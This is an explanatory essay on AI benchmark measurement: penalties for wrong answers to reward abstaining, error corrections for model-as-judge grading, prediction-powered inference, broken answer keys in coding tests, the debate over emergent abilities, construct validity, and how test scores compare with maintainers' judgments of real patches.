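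The incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four other widely used tests, including MMLU and HumanEval.

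Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The accuracy of o4-mini is almost five points higher than that of GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. It scored lower in the first comparison because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

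### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and score answers as follows: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A system that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. One that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would give an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

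The table shows the average score per question for the two invented systems, if System B knows which questions it cannot answer.

| Threshold | Penalty | Either system, always answering | System A, best policy | System B, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, System A scores highest by never answering. The scheme rewards System B for abstaining on questions it is less likely to get right, without requiring a numerical confidence. An evaluator can create the same incentives by giving a credit equal to the threshold, t, for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues did in 2026.

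Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. The new parts are telling the model the penalty and adding it to the main benchmarks rather than creating separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests can change developers' incentives while most leaderboards still reward guessing. Their two-run method lowered all four models' accuracy on the ordinary version of SimpleQA, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty.

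### Whether models respond to penalties

The most serious objection is that models may ignore the stated penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered wrongly more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model needs to be more than 99% sure before it answers, so many of the models would have scored better by never answering.

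In the 2026 experiment, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the two-run method. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough, and without that method all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. The negative scores reflect a failure of the models rather than of the scoring, and an accuracy score would not have shown it.

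Training changes behaviour much more than instructions do. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small Qwen models with the same kind of penalty. On hard competition mathematics, the results were:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining errors but lost about a quarter of all questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. On logic puzzles, the model learned to abstain every time with a penalty of 20. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly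 in larger models.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt gave, but the model responded only weakly and did not match those trained for a single penalty. So far, the evidence is against the hope of Kalai and colleagues that one model could do well at whatever threshold the question states.

### Who sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues argue that a stated threshold makes the grading objective even if the number is arbitrary, and that evaluators can use several. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They also accept that three categories are too few, since an answer can be hedged or partly right, and some errors are worse than others, as a wrong elevator capacity is worse than a wrong acronym.

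OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with better models, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it.

Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute over thresholds by publishing the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate a score with their own penalty for wrong answers. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08. o4-mini is the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a correct one does good.

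## Whether the score measures what it is taken to measure

More runs cannot correct a mistake that is the same every time, such as a wrong answer key or a grader that always rejects a certain style of answer.

### Models as judges

Summaries and long explanations have no single correct wording that a program can check, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. Bean and colleagues found model judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. A judge's verdicts vary from one call to the next, and they can also be consistently biased in one direction.

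While building a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026, *MÖVE*) measured how much grades vary when one model repeats them and when different models grade the same answers. They had GPT-4o mini grade each answer ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grades for a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, depending on which quality the model was grading. They then had models from three companies grade the same 200 answers. The standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large.

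Averaging ten grades from one judge would cut its random variation to less than 0.02, but the disagreement between judges would remain because much of it is systematic. When judging whether an answer was faithful to its source text, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three grades 90% of the time. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference exactly, whereas Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. An evaluator who switched judges would therefore get different scores, and an error bar from repeated grading would not include that difference.

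### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. A system with a true success rate of 80% will appear to have a rate of 76% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), and one with a true rate of 60% will appear to have a rate of 62%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. True rates above two thirds come out too low, and those below come out too high.

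Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed pass rate of 76% becomes (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 80%. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals around the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the raw and true rates were close. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

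The formula corrects an average but not pass@k or pass^k, which also depend on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. The table shows how the same judge would affect the scores of the two invented systems.

| | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, true values | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| System A, judge errs at random in each run | 76% | 99.9% | 25% |
| System B, true values | 80% | 80% | 80% |
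| System B, judge errs at random in each run | 76% | 93% | 47% |
| System B, judge repeats the same mistakes | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Random mistakes by the judge make System B look erratic, although it behaves the same way every time. Putting its pass^5 of 47% into the formula would give 39%, which is even further from the true 80%.

### The cost of the correction

To learn a judge's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator needs people to grade some of the answers too. Those estimates have errors of their own, which widen the interval:

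standard error² = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people also graded. The final division makes matters worse when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

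Suppose a system's true rate is 80%. The judge alone grades 1,000 answers, and both the judge and people grade another 200, of which 160 are correct. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points. Using only the 200 human grades would give a standard error of 2.8 points, so in this case the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before this correction can beat human grades alone, even with unlimited answers for the judge to grade. For a system with a true rate of 80%, both must exceed about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

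### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human grades. It starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of which answers people happened to grade:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the human-graded answers)

Suppose people accept 82% of the 200 answers they grade. A model judge accepts 78% of those but only 76% of the other 1,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better than the rest. The original method gives this 2-point difference full weight (λ = 1), which lowers the estimate to 80%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the estimate's error, so a poor judge has little influence. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), a growing number of studies combine model judges with human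 grades in this way.

For the system with a true rate of 80%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 1.4 points, but centred on 76% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 3.8 points |
| 200 human grades alone | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.8 points |
| PPI++, λ about 0.5 | 2.3 points |

The last method is as precise as using about 310 human grades without a judge, which is a useful but limited saving. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that when new models are at least as good as the judge, even the best method of this kind is worth no more than doubling the number of human grades. Evaluators usually face this limit when they test a new leading model.

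Prediction-powered inference also needs human grades for the system under test. Suppose the 200 graded answers came from an older system with a true rate of 50%. People would accept about 50% of them and the judge about 55%. If the judge accepted 76% of the new system's answers, the estimate with λ at 1 would be 50 + (76 − 55) = 71%, not the true rate of 80%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still give 80%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

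But that advantage depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistake with both systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction, using one set of error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

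Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor. This is sound advice, but it means paying people to grade answers from every new model, which removes much of the saving from using a model judge.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. These tasks had errors such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised accuracy significantly and improved calibration, but did not reliably improve consistency.

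Suppose a system answers every question correctly and always reports 95% confidence. If the answer key is wrong for half of the questions, the system's measured accuracy is 50% and it looks overconfident by 45 points. Once the evaluator removes the faulty questions, its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 5 points too low. Its outcome consistency is 1 in both cases, because a wrong key marks its correct answers wrong in every run. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show whether the key is right.

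Newer tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had earlier recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers considered 249 tasks, or 34% of the total, broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the number at 200. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

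Some tests lower scores by failing correct programs over details missing from the instructions, while others raise scores by checking too little and passing incomplete programs. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. Undeserved passes are probably harder to notice than unfair failures.

Leading models' pass rate on the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of the test must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Readers can't tell from the score how many of those passes were legitimate.

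### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A metric can mislead even when the grader gets every verdict right. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules had produced most of these jumps.

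Suppose a correct answer is L words long and the grader gives credit only if every word is right. If the model gets each word right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L. For an answer of ten words, this gives:

| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
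| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A developer who watched only the right-hand column would see almost no progress as per-word accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, then a jump from 11% to 90% as it rose from 80% to 99%. Giving credit for each correct word would show steady improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement looked smooth.

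Wei replied that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong account. Du and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting ordinary text fell below a threshold, and the change still appeared with smoother metrics. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all, and the 2023 paper did not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

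An all-or-nothing score suits a user who needs the whole answer, and partial credit suits a forecaster who wants early signs of progress. The shape of one curve is not enough to infer that something inside the model changed suddenly. This is also true of pass^k. If System A's success rate rose from 80% to 90% on every question, its pass^5 would rise from 33% to 59%.

### What it takes to validate a metric

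Psychologists use the word "construct" for a property that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores support claims about that property. Under Stanford AIMS Lab's causal definition, the property must exist and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. The lab gives the example of a coding test that produces very stable rankings but takes its questions from a popular tutorial website. If the top models are the ones that trained on that website, the test measures memory rather than coding ability.

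No single statistic can establish validity, so evaluators need several kinds of evidence. They first have to define what they want to measure. For example, someone who calls a system "reliable" has to decide whether a system that fails consistently, like System B, counts as reliable.

Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

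A metric should also give similar results when the measurement is repeated. An evaluator can split the runs or questions in half, compute the metric on each half, and check that the systems rank in much the same order. Agreement between graders matters for the same reason. When two of the experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, though errors of that size would not overturn its main findings.

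A metric that gives stable results can still measure the wrong thing, so an evaluator also has to compare it with other measures. Its scores should agree with measures of the same property and be largely unaffected by differences that don't matter, such as the format of the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checks this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It gives a shared label to benchmarks that are supposed to measure similar things, then compares how each benchmark ranks the models.

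Pairs of reasoning tests ranked systems about as similarly as a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Rankings from many safety tests with the same label barely agreed. The way a test was scored predicted agreement better than its subject did. When Desai and colleagues separated tests graded by a model from all others, subject no longer predicted agreement.

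One example is BBQ, which is often the only social bias test that developers report. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that simply reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, so a developer could raise the score by improving reasoning alone.

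These comparisons flag problems but do not prove that a test is invalid. Two valid tests of "bias" may disagree because they measure different kinds of bias. Tests of different abilities may agree because stronger models are better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for this. Reading the questions, as they did with BBQ, often settles whether a test is valid.

### Rankings and absolute scores

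Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He attributes their success to the fact that rankings carry over from one test to another much better than scores do. In the 2010s, the order of popular image-recognition models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, largely matched their order on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers later built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web images and retrained the main models on it. The ranking was the same, although accuracy figures generally do not carry over even between similar datasets. On this view, a benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another, but not the claim that a model will be right 80% of the time.

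Hardt considers even this limited claim less secure for language models. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This compares the models' potential more fairly, but it also changes the models, so a customer who will use one as released still needs its score from before the extra training.

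Ranking models by their average position across several tests causes another problem, because adding new models can reverse the order of two existing ones even when neither has changed. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tests and loses to it on a third, so X leads. If two weak models then join and finish between Y and X on the third test, but last on the others, X drops to fourth place on the third test and Y takes the overall lead. Averaging scores instead of positions avoids this reversal, but the evaluator then has to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another.

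According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the conditions a benchmark must meet depend on the claim it is used to support. For example, showing that engineers have improved image recognition requires different assumptions from showing that a weather model is good enough to guide policy.

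### From the test to real use

The most useful check on a metric is whether it predicts how a system performs in practice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes close to such a check for programming agents. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them which patches were human-written.

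The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. This is the correction for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. An acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be 41%, so the adjustment may overstate the models' performance.

Even after the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than the pass rates on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. Acceptance rates also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

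The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human programmers usually can. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The study is still good evidence that a test score of 60% does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real requests unaided.

METR's data cannot show which metric best predicts usefulness, because the study took only one patch per task from each model. A direct comparison would need several runs of each task by many systems and a record of how those systems later performed in real work. The evaluator could then use the same runs to rank the systems by average, pass@k and pass^k, and see which ranking came closest to the later results. The best predictor would probably depend on the kind of work.

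The choice of grader could matter as much as the choice of metric. Suppose maintainers would reject half of the work that passes the automatic tests. If they reject System A's work at random, its average falls from 80% to 40% and its pass^5 from 33% to 1%, but its pass@5 is still 92%. If they always reject the same half of System B's solutions, all three of its scores fall to 40%. A company that plans to install patches automatically should therefore have maintainers grade a sample of them before relying on any of these scores.
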